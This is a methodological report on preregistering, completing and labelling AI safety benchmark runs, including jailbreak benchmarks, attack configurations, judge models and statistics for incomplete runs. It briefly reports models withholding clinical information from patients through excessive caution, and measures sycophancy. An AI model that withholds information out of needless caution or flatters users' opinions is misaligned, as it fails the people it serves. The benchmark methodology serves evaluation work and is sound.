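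This range overstates the problem for a benchmark with sealed items. The strength of anchoring may really differ between models and between questions. A researcher could still change only the outlier rule after collecting all the responses. But the experiment shows that someone could claim strong anchoring or none by reporting a few hand-picked combinations.

There is some evidence that registration helps. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered research reported smaller effects and more null results than other research. But researchers who register may ask different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of registration.

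### What to fix and what to leave open

A protocol for a final run should settle at least the following points.

| What to fix | What to write down | What evaluators could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier, settings and access dates | Switch to a version with a more convenient result |
| Items | Hash of the prompt file and number per category | Drop awkward prompts |
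| Attack configurations | All settings, or the hash of a private file that contains them | Run several and report the strongest |
| Judge | Model, version, instructions and rule for borderline responses | Choose among judges after comparing scores |
| Failures | What counts as a failure, how many retries to allow and how to treat what remains | Retry only unfavourable results |
| Sample size | Number of prompts and of attempts at each | Add prompts until a difference appears |
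| Stopping rule | When the run ends and who may see results before then | Stop while the result looks good |
| Threshold | The pass mark and the figure that must meet it | Move the pass mark |
| Analysis | Formula, main comparison and any correction for multiple tests | Report the most striking comparison |

The stopping rule matters even when evaluators plan the right number of prompts. If they compare two equally safe systems five times, at equal intervals through the prompts, and stop at the first difference significant at the 5% level, they will find such a difference about 14% of the time.

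A model named in the protocol may become unavailable before the run, as two of the MLCommons team's choices did. Evaluators can plan for this by registering a ranked list of substitutes or a commitment to proceed with the remaining systems. Vaccaro also recommends recording access dates, because a provider may change a model without changing its name. Even when the plan gives an exact identifier, a different model may respond. Gringras had to exclude records that the wrong Gemini model had produced.

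Evaluators can leave much undecided before the final run. They don't have to predict which responses will be interesting, and they can look for unexpected patterns if they label those analyses as exploratory. They can also register in advance how a pilot result will determine which version they run. Vaccaro gives the example of a plan to add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and to use harder items if it is above 90%.

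### A sample protocol

The chatbot team could have registered this protocol on 1 March, nine days before its run:

1. **Question.** How often does the chosen attack draw an unsafe response from the chatbot?
2. **System.** Version 2.3 of the chatbot through its public interface, with default settings and filters on. If the company withdraws this version before the run, the team will keep the prompts sealed and register a new plan.
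3. **Items.** The 400 prompts in the file with the published hash, 40 in each of ten categories. The team will not remove any prompt after the run starts.
4. **Attack.** Configuration 4, with the settings in a private file whose hash the team publishes. Each prompt gets one attempt.
5. **Judge.** The named open-weight model with the instructions of 28 February. Borderline responses count as safe.
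6. **Failures.** The software will resend a request up to twice after an error message or an empty response. It will apply this rule before the judge sees anything. If any prompt still has no verdict, the team will report the run as incomplete.
7. **Stopping.** The run ends after all 400 prompts. Nobody will see verdicts or totals before then.
8. **Main result.** Unsafe responses divided by scored responses, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side.
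9. **Threshold.** The chatbot passes if the upper end of that interval is below 30%.
10. **Second hypothesis.** The attack succeeds more often on the 40 privacy prompts than on the other 360. The team will report the difference with a 95% confidence interval.
11. **Other analyses.** The team will label them exploratory.
12. **Development history.** The team tried six attack configurations and two versions of the judge's instructions on 100 other prompts.
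13. **Deviations.** The team will record each one with its date and reason, and will also report the planned analysis wherever it can.

With 104 unsafe responses, the interval runs from 21.7% to 30.3%, so the chatbot fails. Without the ninth point, the team could have announced that 26% was comfortably below 30%. Without the third, it could have called two of the prompts with unsafe verdicts ambiguous and dropped them, which would have let the chatbot pass.

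A vague protocol would not have prevented either move. "We will score responses with a language model and exclude invalid ones" describes almost any analysis the team might later prefer. The team can test a protocol by giving it to two colleagues with invented responses and verdicts that include errors and borderline cases. If the colleagues calculate different scores, the protocol is too vague. The team can also register the analysis code after trying it on the development results.

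Another objection is that researchers can explore widely and then register only the version that worked. To address this, Vaccaro's template requires them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried. Publishing the code would not be enough, because it reproduces only the version they kept. Some researchers will lie about what they tried, but a sealed test set limits what they can gain by doing so.

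The more serious fraud would be to run the sealed prompts secretly, choose the best analysis and then register it. To prevent this, the team could have an outside organisation draw and encrypt the prompts and withhold the key until the protocol is time-stamped.

### Registering before and after the pilot

Benchmark builders can't register everything at the start, because they run pilots partly to find out which attack, judge and sample size to use. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem for researchers who train predictive models, and proposes a two-part form. Before training, researchers answer nine questions about the problem, the data, the measure of success and the comparison models. After training but before testing, they answer five more. They describe the finished model, state whether they have already accessed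 the test data and list any changes to their earlier answers.

The early questions matter because researchers can make a problem easier while they work on it. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model can be almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten reposts, because very few posts do, but when the task is to predict the number of reposts, it explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both might publish the first result as a success and omit the second.

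Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the form while predicting teenage depression from survey data in 90-minute sessions. Several had to be reminded to commit to specific choices. One registered a method for filling in missing values, later decided another was better, but kept to the original because of the form. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described going back to the test data to improve the model. The study was tiny and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much registration improves results, but it does suggest that people can fill in the form without understanding why they should use the test data only once.

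The two-part form suits a safety benchmark. Before development, the builders can register which behaviour they will measure, what counts as unsafe and which comparison matters most. After development, they can add the chosen attack, judge and sample size to the registration, then open the sealed prompts.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a broader protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, intended particularly for small and medium-sized teams. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third of six phases, before they run pilots. If a pilot reveals a problem, they adjust their protocol and document the change. In their final report, they explain every deviation from the registered plan.

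Documented changes after a pilot are reasonable because the team has not yet collected its final data. However, Carro and colleagues also tell evaluators to look for unexpected patterns in the full data and adjust the analysis plan. Following that advice, the chatbot team could drop its privacy prompts after the final run and document the decision. Readers would know about the change but not whether the team would have made it with a different result. For a final score, evaluators should register an updated protocol after the pilot and report the original analysis alongside any later adjustment.

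Official guidance does not fill this gap. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide to testing language models, NIST AI 800-2, whose comment period ended on 31 March 2026. The draft recommends that evaluators define their objectives and choose benchmarks that meet them, and it focuses on what models can do. Adoption is voluntary, so the guide can't require a benchmark team to register anything. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and advice on building new evaluations, and both exclusions apply to a new jailbreak benchmark.

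### A registered study of scaffolds

Gringras calls preregistration virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation, and his own study of scaffolds, the software wrapped around models, is one of the exceptions. He tested six models on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, correct refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

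- In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer.
- In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

Before collecting data, Gringras registered four hypotheses on the OSF about whether scaffolds change measured safety, whether the change differs between models, whether it differs between benchmarks, and whether it follows the scaffold's complexity. The discarded engineering pilot influenced none of them. He also registered a margin of 2 percentage points, within which he would treat a scaffold as making no practical difference.

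ReAct lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but well inside the fixed margin. The multi-agent scaffold had an effect of the same size, while map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points. Without a fixed margin, a researcher could have presented the 0.8 points as either a loss of safety or no meaningful change.

A registered test can still give a misleading impression. The test for the fourth hypothesis found a very strong downward trend as scaffolds became more complex. But average scores were 75.9% for direct answers, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for multi-agent and 68.6% for map-reduce, so nearly all of the trend came from map-reduce. Gringras reported the registered test and explained why the pattern looked more like a sudden drop than a steady decline.

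Gringras also listed 29 analytic choices in advance, such as which judge to use and where to cut off long responses. He planned to repeat the analysis under about 1,000 to 2,000 combinations of these choices. The paper's main check varies only three choices, in 18 combinations, and an exploratory check varies nine, in 384. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18 combinations of the main check and in 233 of the 256 exploratory combinations that included it. The main finding is therefore robust to the choices Gringras varied, but he tested fewer combinations than he had planned.

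The paper's log has nine entries for departures from the plan. Gringras marks four as resolved because the final version now follows the registration. These are the other five:

| Subject | Registered plan | Final study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five | Six, with Mistral Large 2 added before unblinding |
| Maximum response length | 1,024 tokens for direct answers, 2,048 with scaffolds | 1,024 for all, because of a configuration error |
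| Main statistical model | A mixed model with a separate baseline for each test case | Logistic regression with errors grouped by test case |
| Combinations of analytic choices | About 1,000 to 2,000 | 18 main and 384 exploratory |
| Context length | Not specified | Short contexts only in the main analysis |

The last row shows how an omission in a plan leaves a choice open. Gringras had collected data with both short and long contexts, and the registration did not specify which would be the main dataset.

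### What registration caught and missed

Registering the protocol in advance helped most clearly with scoring. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras had used a keyword-based program to identify refusals, although the registered plan specified a language model as judge. The two methods agreed poorly. When he returned to the registered judge, four of five exploratory findings changed substantially. One apparent effect went from −14.2 points to +3.6, and a measured rate of information leakage fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

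Switching judges after seeing the results would normally be suspicious, but the registration showed that Gringras had chosen the language model before he had any results. Still, the registration did not stop him from publishing the earlier scores. A plan works only if someone checks the code against it, preferably before the final run.

The error in response length is another example. The plan made the mistake recognisable, but scaffolded answers still had only half the intended limit. On the refusal benchmark, 695 of the 1,656 Gemini responses with detailed logs had a final step of at least 1,000 tokens, so the limit may have cut many of them short. Software that reads its settings from the registered file would prevent this kind of error.

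Registration also failed to reveal that one set of items measured the wrong thing. Gringras had registered a precise plan that used 500 questions to test sycophancy, but the questions asked about facts, such as whether the model uses a particular technical component. Someone who checked a few dozen of them against the definition of sycophancy would probably have noticed.

Gringras added 500 genuine sycophancy items through an addendum and kept the original questions as a control to test whether scaffolds disrupt factual recall. This was a sensible repair. He had registered a specific prediction for each of the four benchmarks, and only the one about sycophancy came true, with an improvement of 2.1 points under the multi-agent scaffold. That result is based entirely on the new items, so its strength as evidence depends partly on whether the addendum predates the first responses to them.

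Gringras found other errors only when he read the raw responses. In a small side test of commercial agent software, the scoring program sometimes read the pronoun "I" as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. This error inflated the gap between two products to 48 points, and the gap fell to 15 after he corrected the program. Repeating the analysis under many combinations of analytical choices had not exposed the error.

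### How Gringras labelled each part

Gringras assigned a registration status to each part of the study instead of calling the whole paper preregistered.

| Part | Evaluations | Status in the paper | What a reader should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison of scaffolds | 60,112 | Preregistered | Sycophancy items came through an addendum |
| Factual recall | 12,000 | Preregistered | Gringras first mistook these items for a sycophancy test |
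| Second phase, on the wording of scaffold instructions | 14,400 | Preregistered separately | All 600 items also appear in the main dataset |
| Comparison of question formats | 4,400 | Exploratory, with the design frozen before data collection | The idea came from the main results |

The label for the second phase is too generous. Gringras reused items, counted all the records although the plan excluded errors, and did not run the planned statistical tests. He calls the results purely descriptive in the text, and "descriptive" would have been a better label in the table too. The deviation log covers only the main registration, so readers relying on it would miss the reused items. It also omits the replacement of the sycophancy items, which the paper explains elsewhere.

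The format comparison shows that registration need not prevent discovery. Gringras noticed that map-reduce usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before the model worked on their parts. He then designed an experiment that presented the same questions with and without options. Measured safety or ability changed by about 5 to 20 points on four of the five question sets, which is one of the paper's most important findings. Registration only prevented Gringras from presenting the idea as one he had held from the beginning.

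### *IatroBench*

*IatroBench*, Gringras's benchmark of clinical omissions, shows how a plan can fail in one respect and help in another. It has 60 clinical scenarios, including 22 pairs in which a patient asks about a case and a doctor asks about a similar one.

The 540 pilot scores that Gringras included against his plan cover 18 scenarios with five repetitions each. The other 245 scores come from a single repetition of the remaining 42 scenarios, so less than a third of the scenarios supply more than two thirds of the scores. Gringras also used the pilots to select the scenarios. Apart from the controls, he kept only those that had triggered excessive caution in at least four models. The high rates of withheld information partly reflect this selection, and he warns that they apply only to scenarios of this kind.

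The registered rule for failures worked better. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33.2% of the doctors' questions and for none of the patients' questions. If an empty response gets the worst possible score, GPT-5.2 appears to withhold more from doctors. Under the registered rule, which excludes empty responses, it appears to withhold more from patients, like the other five models. The choice of rule reverses the conclusion, so it matters that Gringras made it in advance. The registered rule may still not be the best one, because it leaves only 17 of the 22 pairs for GPT-5.2, and those may differ from the five it removes.

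## Incomplete runs: what can be calculated and how to label them

Long runs often end with some results missing. Evaluators can set a rule in advance for treating failed requests, but they still won't have the missing responses. If they know which items are missing and why, they can work out how far the loss could have changed the score, and sometimes estimate the score of the full run.

### How runs lose data

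| What goes wrong | What is missing | How the loss can be related to safety |
|---|---|---|
| The software crashes or the connection fails | Requests in progress | Usually unrelated, unless certain prompts cause the crash |
| The money or time runs out | Prompts at the end of the file | Depends on the order of the file |
| The owner withdraws the model | All remaining prompts, or the whole system | The owner may have found a safety problem |
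| A response reaches the output limit | Part or all of a long response | Detailed harmful answers are longer than refusals |
| A filter blocks the response | The response | Filters mostly act on the most hazardous requests |
| The scoring program can't read the answer | The verdict | Some attacks produce oddly formatted answers |
| The judge returns no verdict | The verdict | A judge may refuse to process the worst responses |

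If the connection fails at random on 5% of requests, the sample is slightly smaller but not biased. An output limit can bias the score. A refusal may take 30 words and a detailed harmful answer 1,500, so if evaluators discard every response that reaches the limit, they will mostly discard unsafe ones, and the system will look safer than it is.

Whether an empty response counts as missing data depends on the system under test. If evaluators are testing a chatbot with its filters and a filter blocks a response, they can count the response as safe, because a user would also have received nothing. If they are testing the model alone, the result is missing, because they don't know what the model would have answered.

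### A run with 700 of 1,000 prompts scored

Suppose a team plans to send 1,000 prompts to a chatbot, which passes if no more than 10% of its responses are unsafe. The run stops after 700 responses have been scored, 35 of them unsafe. The observed rate is 35 ÷ 700, or 5.0%, which would pass comfortably if it held for all 1,000 prompts.

To find the limits on the full-run rate, the team can first assume that all 300 missing responses would have been safe, and then that all would have been unsafe:

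lowest possible rate = 35 ÷ 1,000 = 3.5%

highest possible rate = (35 + 300) ÷ 1,000 = 33.5%

The team has therefore not shown that the chatbot meets the 10% limit. The chatbot would fail if more than 65 of the 300 missing responses (about 22%) were unsafe. The team should report this threshold too, because a reader may know enough about the missing prompts to judge whether that rate is plausible.

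The difference between the two limits equals the share of missing prompts. If the observed rate is 5%, the upper limit exceeds 10% once more than about 5% of prompts are missing. The limits don't account for errors in the judge's verdicts, which add further uncertainty.

**A random loss.** Suppose the money ran out, and the software had shuffled the prompts before the run. The 300 unsent prompts are then a random sample of the 1,000, which statisticians call data missing completely at random. The team can expect about 15 of them to draw unsafe responses, and 5.0% is a fair estimate of the full-run rate. Its standard error is:

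√(p(1 − p) ÷ n × (N − n) ÷ (N − 1)) = √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 700 × 300 ÷ 999) ≈ 0.45 percentage points

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of scored prompts and N is the number planned. The 95% interval runs from 4.1% to 5.9%. To generalise to new prompts of the same kind, the team drops the last factor, and the interval widens to between 3.4% and 6.6%. Either way, the chatbot's rate is very likely below 10%.

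**A missing hazard.** If the software had sent the prompts in order of hazard, the 300 unsent prompts might all concern weapons. The counts would be the same, but the team would know nothing about the chatbot's responses on weapons. The full-run rate would be 4.1% if 2% of those responses were unsafe, and 15.5% if 40% were. The team could still report the 5.0% as a complete result for the other hazards, but it could not calculate a result for all hazards from it.

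Shuffling the file takes one line of code. Shuffling within each hazard and then sending items from each hazard in turn is even better, because a run that stops early will have covered the hazards about equally.

**An uneven loss.** Suppose 400 of the 1,000 prompts concern weapons, and a series of faults hit these prompts more often than the others. The run scored 150 weapons prompts, with 21 unsafe responses (14%), and 550 other prompts, with 14 unsafe responses (2.5%). The team should weight each rate by the planned number of prompts:

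0.4 × 14% + 0.6 × 2.5% ≈ 7.1%

The simple rate of 5.0% was too low because it gave the weapons prompts too little weight. The new estimate has a 95% interval of about 5.4% to 8.9%. The estimate is valid only if the faults occurred at random within each hazard. Statisticians call this kind of loss "missing at random", meaning that it depends only on things the team has recorded.

**A loss that depends on the response.** In the worst case, unsafe responses are more likely to go missing because they are unsafe, or because they are long. Suppose a full run would have produced 100 unsafe responses and 900 safe ones. An output limit removes 65 of the unsafe responses and 235 of the safe ones. The team again sees 35 unsafe responses out of 700, although the true rate is 10%. In general:

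observed odds of an unsafe response = true odds × (share of unsafe responses scored ÷ share of safe responses scored)

In this example, the true odds are 100 to 900, and the two shares are 35% and 74%. The team can't calculate them from its own results, because it doesn't know which missing responses were unsafe.

To check for signs that the loss wasn't random, the team can compare the missing prompts with the scored ones on hazard, attack and length. If other systems completed the same run, the team can also check whether they responded unsafely more often to the missing prompts than to the scored ones. A clear difference would rule out a random loss, but the lack of one wouldn't prove the loss was random. If the response itself caused the loss, the team can rely only on the limits of 3.5% and 33.5%.

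### From 62,808 records to 60,112

Gringras reported the losses in his scaffold study clearly enough that readers can reconstruct the total. The plan covered 2,617 items, six models and four configurations.

| Step | Records |
|---|---|
| Planned | 62,808 |
| Empty responses, 519 of them at the output limit | −625 |
| No verdict even after a second attempt by the judge | −5 |
| Gemini sycophancy records from the wrong model | −2,000 |
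| GPT-5.2 sycophancy records with another item's prompt | −66 |
| Analysed | 60,112 |

The judge originally failed on 1,001 responses, and the second attempt produced verdicts for 996 of them. A judge can change between attempts, so Gringras also had it rescore 10,870 responses that already had labels. It gave the same label to 98.3% of them, so the recovered verdicts are probably comparable with the rest.

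The losses amount to 4.3% of the plan, but they weren't random. Empty responses and failed judgements removed 3.2% of the records on the refusal benchmark and only 0.5% on the multiple-choice benchmarks (calculated from the published totals). The refusal benchmark requires free-text responses, which are more likely to reach the output limit.

The wrong Gemini records left a gap with larger consequences. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall score for direct answers, 89.6%, ahead of 85.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but this lead is almost certainly a result of the missing data. Gringras notes that Gemini's average covers only three benchmarks. The missing one, sycophancy, is by far the hardest, and only 33.8% of direct answers from the other five models resisted it. Opus scored about 94% on the three benchmarks that both models completed. To match Opus on all four, Gemini would have had to resist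 sycophancy on about two thirds of the items, while the best of the other models managed 49%.

The study's main finding, a drop of 7.3 points in the average safety score under map-reduce, holds despite the excluded records. The Gemini sycophancy records are missing from every configuration, but if all 696 other excluded records had been unsafe direct answers, the drop would still be 3.8 points. The 0.8-point drop for the ReAct scaffold is less certain, because exclusions on this scale could reverse it.

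### Unreadable answers

Gringras counted answers that the scoring program couldn't read as unsafe, and also repeated the comparison without them. He called the first analysis "intention-to-treat" and the second "per-protocol", terms medical researchers use when they face a similar choice about patients who drop out of a trial.

| Model and scaffold | Unreadable, direct | Unreadable, with scaffold | Change if unsafe | Change if excluded |
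|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct | 1.0% | 3.4% | −1.6 points | +0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, map-reduce | 0.3% | 5.7% | −14.7 points | −10.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, map-reduce | 3.2% | 1.1% | −23.1 points | −25.0 points |

Depending on the choice, ReAct appears to make Gemini either less safe or safer. The unreadable answers may have had a technical cause. Gringras reached Gemini through three services, and the program failed to read 3.0% of its multiple-choice answers from one of them but 0.6% from each of the others. Calls through the service with the higher failure rate had an output limit of 1,024 tokens. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the services may have handled different mixtures of questions, but it's a good reason not to interpret the 1.6 points as a change in the model's behaviour.

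Whether to count an unreadable answer as a failure or exclude it depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company that needs usable answers should count it as a failure, while a researcher studying how the model behaves may prefer to exclude it. Evaluators should report both results and state which one they planned to use.

### Lost systems and a dropped attack

A benchmark run can also lose whole models. Maple and colleagues planned to test five models with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones, but two of their ten models became unavailable. Three smaller and five larger models remained, so if the original panel followed the plan, both lost models came from the smaller group.

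The average resilience gap was about 21 points for the smaller models but 7.57 points for all eight remaining models, so the average for the larger models must be close to zero. If the two lost small models had resembled the other small ones, the average for all ten would have been about 10 points.

The loss could also affect the grades of models that completed the run. MLCommons grades models against a reference model, which is the second-best of the smaller models on plain prompts. If one of the lost models had done better than the current reference, a different model with an equal or lower unsafe rate would have been the reference. Every other model would then have looked the same or worse by comparison.

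Maple and colleagues also dropped one of their twelve attacks after finding that the judge couldn't assess it properly. It was the only attack in its category with results to report, so the published figures cover seven of the benchmark's eight attack categories.

The bounds from the 1,000-prompt example work here too. The other eleven attacks had an average success rate of 18.65%. If all attacks have equal weight, the average for twelve must lie between:

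(11 × 18.65%) ÷ 12 = 17.1% and (11 × 18.65% + 100%) ÷ 12 = 25.4%

If the dropped attack had succeeded as often as the most successful category, at 35.7%, the average would have been 20.1%. Dropping it was still right, since a wrong verdict is no better than a missing one. But the published average covers only eleven attacks, and a later version with a repaired judge may produce a higher figure even if the models haven't changed.

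### Stopping because of the results

A run can also be incomplete because the evaluators stopped it when the results looked good. Suppose 12% of a chatbot's responses are actually unsafe and the limit is 10%. The chance that the measured rate falls below the limit is about 2% after 1,000 prompts, but 23% after 100. A team that checks after every 100 prompts and stops the first time the rate is below the limit therefore has at least a 23% chance of reporting a pass, and each further check raises that chance.

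Significance tests have the same problem. Five equally spaced looks at two equally safe systems, as in the previous section, raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%, and further looks raise it more:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Five separate tests on fresh data would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The figure for five looks is lower because each look includes the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

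Evaluators who want the option of stopping early can use a stricter test each time they check the results. The Pocock boundary, a standard method from clinical trials, keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. For five equally spaced checks, it requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors at each check instead of the usual 1.96, or a significance level of about 1.6%.

Suppose a team plans to send 1,000 prompts to each of two chatbots and check the results after every 200. At the second check, each chatbot has answered 400 prompts, one with 28 unsafe responses (7.0%) and the other with 46 (11.5%). The rates differ by 2.2 standard errors. This would be significant in an ordinary test, but it doesn't reach the Pocock boundary, so the team has to continue.

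Under this method, if the run continues to the end, the final difference must also reach 2.41 standard errors, so the team will miss some real differences that a single test would have found. When a run stops early, the measured difference is usually larger than the true one, because a lucky result makes stopping more likely.

If the benchmark has a pass mark and a fixed list of prompts, a simpler rule is to stop the run once the remaining prompts can't change the outcome. In the 1,000-prompt example, the chatbot fails at its 101st unsafe response and passes once its unsafe responses plus the unsent prompts total 100 or fewer. A chatbot with an unsafe rate of 40% would fail after about 250 prompts, but one with a rate of 5% would need about 950 to pass, so the rule saves money mainly on systems with high unsafe rates.

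Software can apply either rule to the results and tell the team only whether to continue, while the remaining prompts stay sealed.

### A minimum label

An incomplete result needs a label that a reader can understand without reading the full paper. This label is for the version of the example in which the weapons prompts were at the end of the file.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Provisional result from an incomplete run |
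| Planned and scored | 1,000 prompts planned, 700 scored, one response to each |
| Reasons for loss | Budget spent; all 300 weapons prompts unsent; nobody had seen any verdicts |
| Result | 35 unsafe responses, or 5.0%, on the hazards other than weapons |
| Bounds for the full run | 3.5% to 33.5% |
| Protocol | Version 1.2, registered on 1 March |
| Permitted use | Finding weaknesses on the hazards tested; not for deciding whether the chatbot meets the 10% limit or for ranking it against systems with complete runs |

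If the software had shuffled the prompts, the bounds would stay the same, but the team could also report the estimate of 4.1% to 5.9% and the assumption behind it. The status would still be "incomplete", because the protocol called for 1,000 prompts. The team could present the estimate as good evidence that the chatbot meets the limit, but not as the final score.

People often copy a percentage without its label. Writing "35 of 700 scored, 1,000 planned" in the results table makes this harder, because readers can tell from the figures alone that the run is incomplete.

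### How existing releases label their results

Few published results come with this much information. Reuel and colleagues applied their Evaluation Cards format to about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields in their format.

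Evaluation Cards can attach a warning to one part of a benchmark rather than the whole, which would suit a run that missed only the weapons prompts. But "completeness" in this system means the share of documentation fields filled in, so a well-documented run that scored only 700 of 1,000 prompts could still get a high value. The platform also leaves the documentation of repairs made during a run to preregistration records, so readers may have to look there to learn what went wrong.

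MLCommons has used stronger warnings. Vidgen and colleagues called their 2024 benchmark preliminary and stated that it had tests for seven of its 13 hazard categories. They also hid the models' names and said that the results were meant to explain the approach and gather comments, and should not be used to assess safety.

A later MLCommons release, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, gives less guidance. Its results page covers 39 text-based systems, identified only by number, and reports that 35 of them received a lower grade under attack than on plain prompts. Six of these fell by two grades. The page describes the results as "initial" but doesn't list permitted uses or give the number of planned or scored prompts. For each system, it also labels the plain test "Demo" and the attacked test "Official" without explaining the difference. The labels may simply refer to different prompt sets, but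 a reader could reasonably wonder whether the plain test was a trial run.

Hiding the names prevents people from choosing a product based on a preliminary score. But it doesn't make the overall finding more reliable, and it stops outsiders from checking a result by testing the same system.

Reynolds published the results of a very small pilot with an unusually clear label. Three models each answered 18 items. Of the 54 responses, 36 fully succeeded at the task and 46 followed the stated policy. Reynolds calls the pilot a development artifact. It is meant for finding faults in the items, the scoring instructions and the judge, and Reynolds says the evidence doesn't support certifying a system, ranking vendors or giving a general safety score.

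He also groups the 54 responses by their 18 items instead of treating them as independent results. With this grouping, most of the intervals for the judge's agreement with his own labels were too wide to show that it did better than a judge that always gave the same answer. The label on an incomplete run should therefore state the number of different items as well as the number of responses.

### When to withhold a number

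Sometimes a result should be withheld rather than published with a label. Maple and colleagues publish unsafe rates for each hazard, averaged over all eight models, and overall results for each model, but withhold the results for each model on each hazard. An MLCommons member organisation had suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, and Maple and colleagues agreed but could not provide them.

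Part of the problem is that each hazard has only 24 seed prompts, so one unsafe response to a plain prompt changes a model's unsafe rate by 4.2 percentage points. Even if all 24 responses were safe, the true unsafe rate could be as high as about 12% at 95% confidence. A table of such results could lead readers to rank models when there are too few prompts to show a real difference between them.

The other part is the judge, which returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe, with no measure of its confidence, and had error rates above the team's target. A margin of error based on the number of prompts would have left out the judge's mistakes and made the results look more certain than they were. This argument also applies to the overall results for each model, which Maple and colleagues do publish. Those results use 264 seed prompts instead of 24, so chance matters less, but adding prompts doesn't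 correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

Besides accuracy, MLCommons considered the worst realistic harm each disclosure could cause, and treated every disclosure as irreversible. It looked closely at indiscriminate weapons because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and because causing them takes specialised knowledge. For this hazard, it expects to publish at most averages over all the models tested. Experts advised that results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it, so MLCommons plans to publish them once it can give margins of error.

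Evaluators can sometimes publish an uncertain number if they state clearly what it can't support. Gringras estimated how reliably a single average over his four benchmarks would measure a model's safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. He published the figure and advised against using such an average to decide whether to release a model. The wide interval is useful to a reader who was planning to use the average that way. A rate for one model on one hazard, published on its own, would be more likely to mislead.

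Withholding results can also create missing data. If a company can block publication after seeing its score, the systems that remain in the table will look safer than the full group. MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice, but its policy let them block publication of results for these open-weight models only if a licence or the terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. An evaluation team can introduce the same bias by finishing the runs that go well and shelving the others as "incomplete". The team should therefore specify in the protocol, in advance, when it will withhold a result. The report should list every run the team started, with its planned and scored counts, even where it omits the rate.

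## When a development run can count as the final score

Evaluators sometimes finish a development run and find nothing to fix. Another run on sealed prompts would cost more and might give nearly the same score, so they want to publish the development score instead. Whether they can depends on what they want to claim and how they used the results.

### Four kinds of claim

A verified failure in a development run proves that the system can fail. If a chatbot explains how to commit a serious crime, and people who read the response confirm that it is harmful, the failure counts even if the team tried thirty versions of the prompt first. The team should report the exact version of the chatbot and the number of attempts, because a failure that appears once in 500 attempts is a different problem from one that appears every time. People must confirm the failure because a long search also finds harmless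 responses that an automated judge has mistakenly marked as harmful.

To estimate a failure rate, a team needs items that nobody has used for tuning. In the chatbot example, the 31% rate from development proved that the attack could work, but the 26% rate on sealed prompts was the better estimate of how often it works. If the team had tested only one configuration, with settings from a published paper, and had changed nothing afterwards, the development rate would have contained no selection error and the team could have reported it as the final score.

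To rank systems, evaluators must do equal tuning for every system and leave out any system they used to choose the attacks. Errors that affect all systems alike, such as those from unusually difficult prompts, do less damage to a ranking than to a rate.

The claim that a danger is absent needs the most evidence. If none of 400 sealed prompts draws an unsafe response, the team can be 95% confident that the attack would succeed on fewer than about 0.75% of such prompts. That limit applies only to this attack, and a weak attack would also have drawn no unsafe responses. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, attacks that encode the request succeeded less than 15% of the time. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have failed to understand the prompts, in which case a more capable successor could produce more unsafe responses.

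A wide search during development helps with this last claim. If a team tries twenty configurations on the same 100 development prompts and none draws an unsafe response, it can be 95% confident that none of the twenty would draw one more than about 3% of the time. Trying more configurations doesn't weaken this limit, because picking the highest of many rates can only make the system look less safe. But the limit doesn't cover configurations the team didn't try, and it is invalid if the developer trained the system on those prompts.

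### Five questions, in order

Evaluators can work out what a run supports by asking five questions. Problems with the early ones are usually harder to repair.

1. Did any choice depend on these results? The choice may concern the attack, the judge, the prompts or whether to publish this run instead of another. If one did, the run can't provide the final score, unless the evaluators followed a rule they had written beforehand and the analysis allows for it.
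2. Were the items and systems separate from earlier tuning? A run after which nobody changed anything is still biased if the team used the same prompts to pick the attack a month earlier. If the team tuned on only one of the systems, it can drop that system from the ranking and keep the rest.
3. Did the evaluators set the stopping point beforehand? If they stopped because the result looked good, the result is provisional.
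4. Did the run finish? If not, the evaluators should report an incomplete run, with bounds for the missing items.
5. Is the tested system the one the developer released? If not, the score belongs to the tested version, and the results table should name it.

A run that passes all five questions can stand as the final score, even if the evaluators called it a pilot. The decision to publish, covered by the first question, is easy to overlook. Suppose 12% of a chatbot's responses are truly unsafe and the limit is 10%. A run of 400 prompts has about a 12% chance of passing. If the team would publish a passing pilot as final, but would respond to a failing one by fixing something minor and running 400 new prompts, the chatbot gets two chances and its probability of passing rises to about 23%. If the pilot passed, readers would see only a clean run with no changes afterward.

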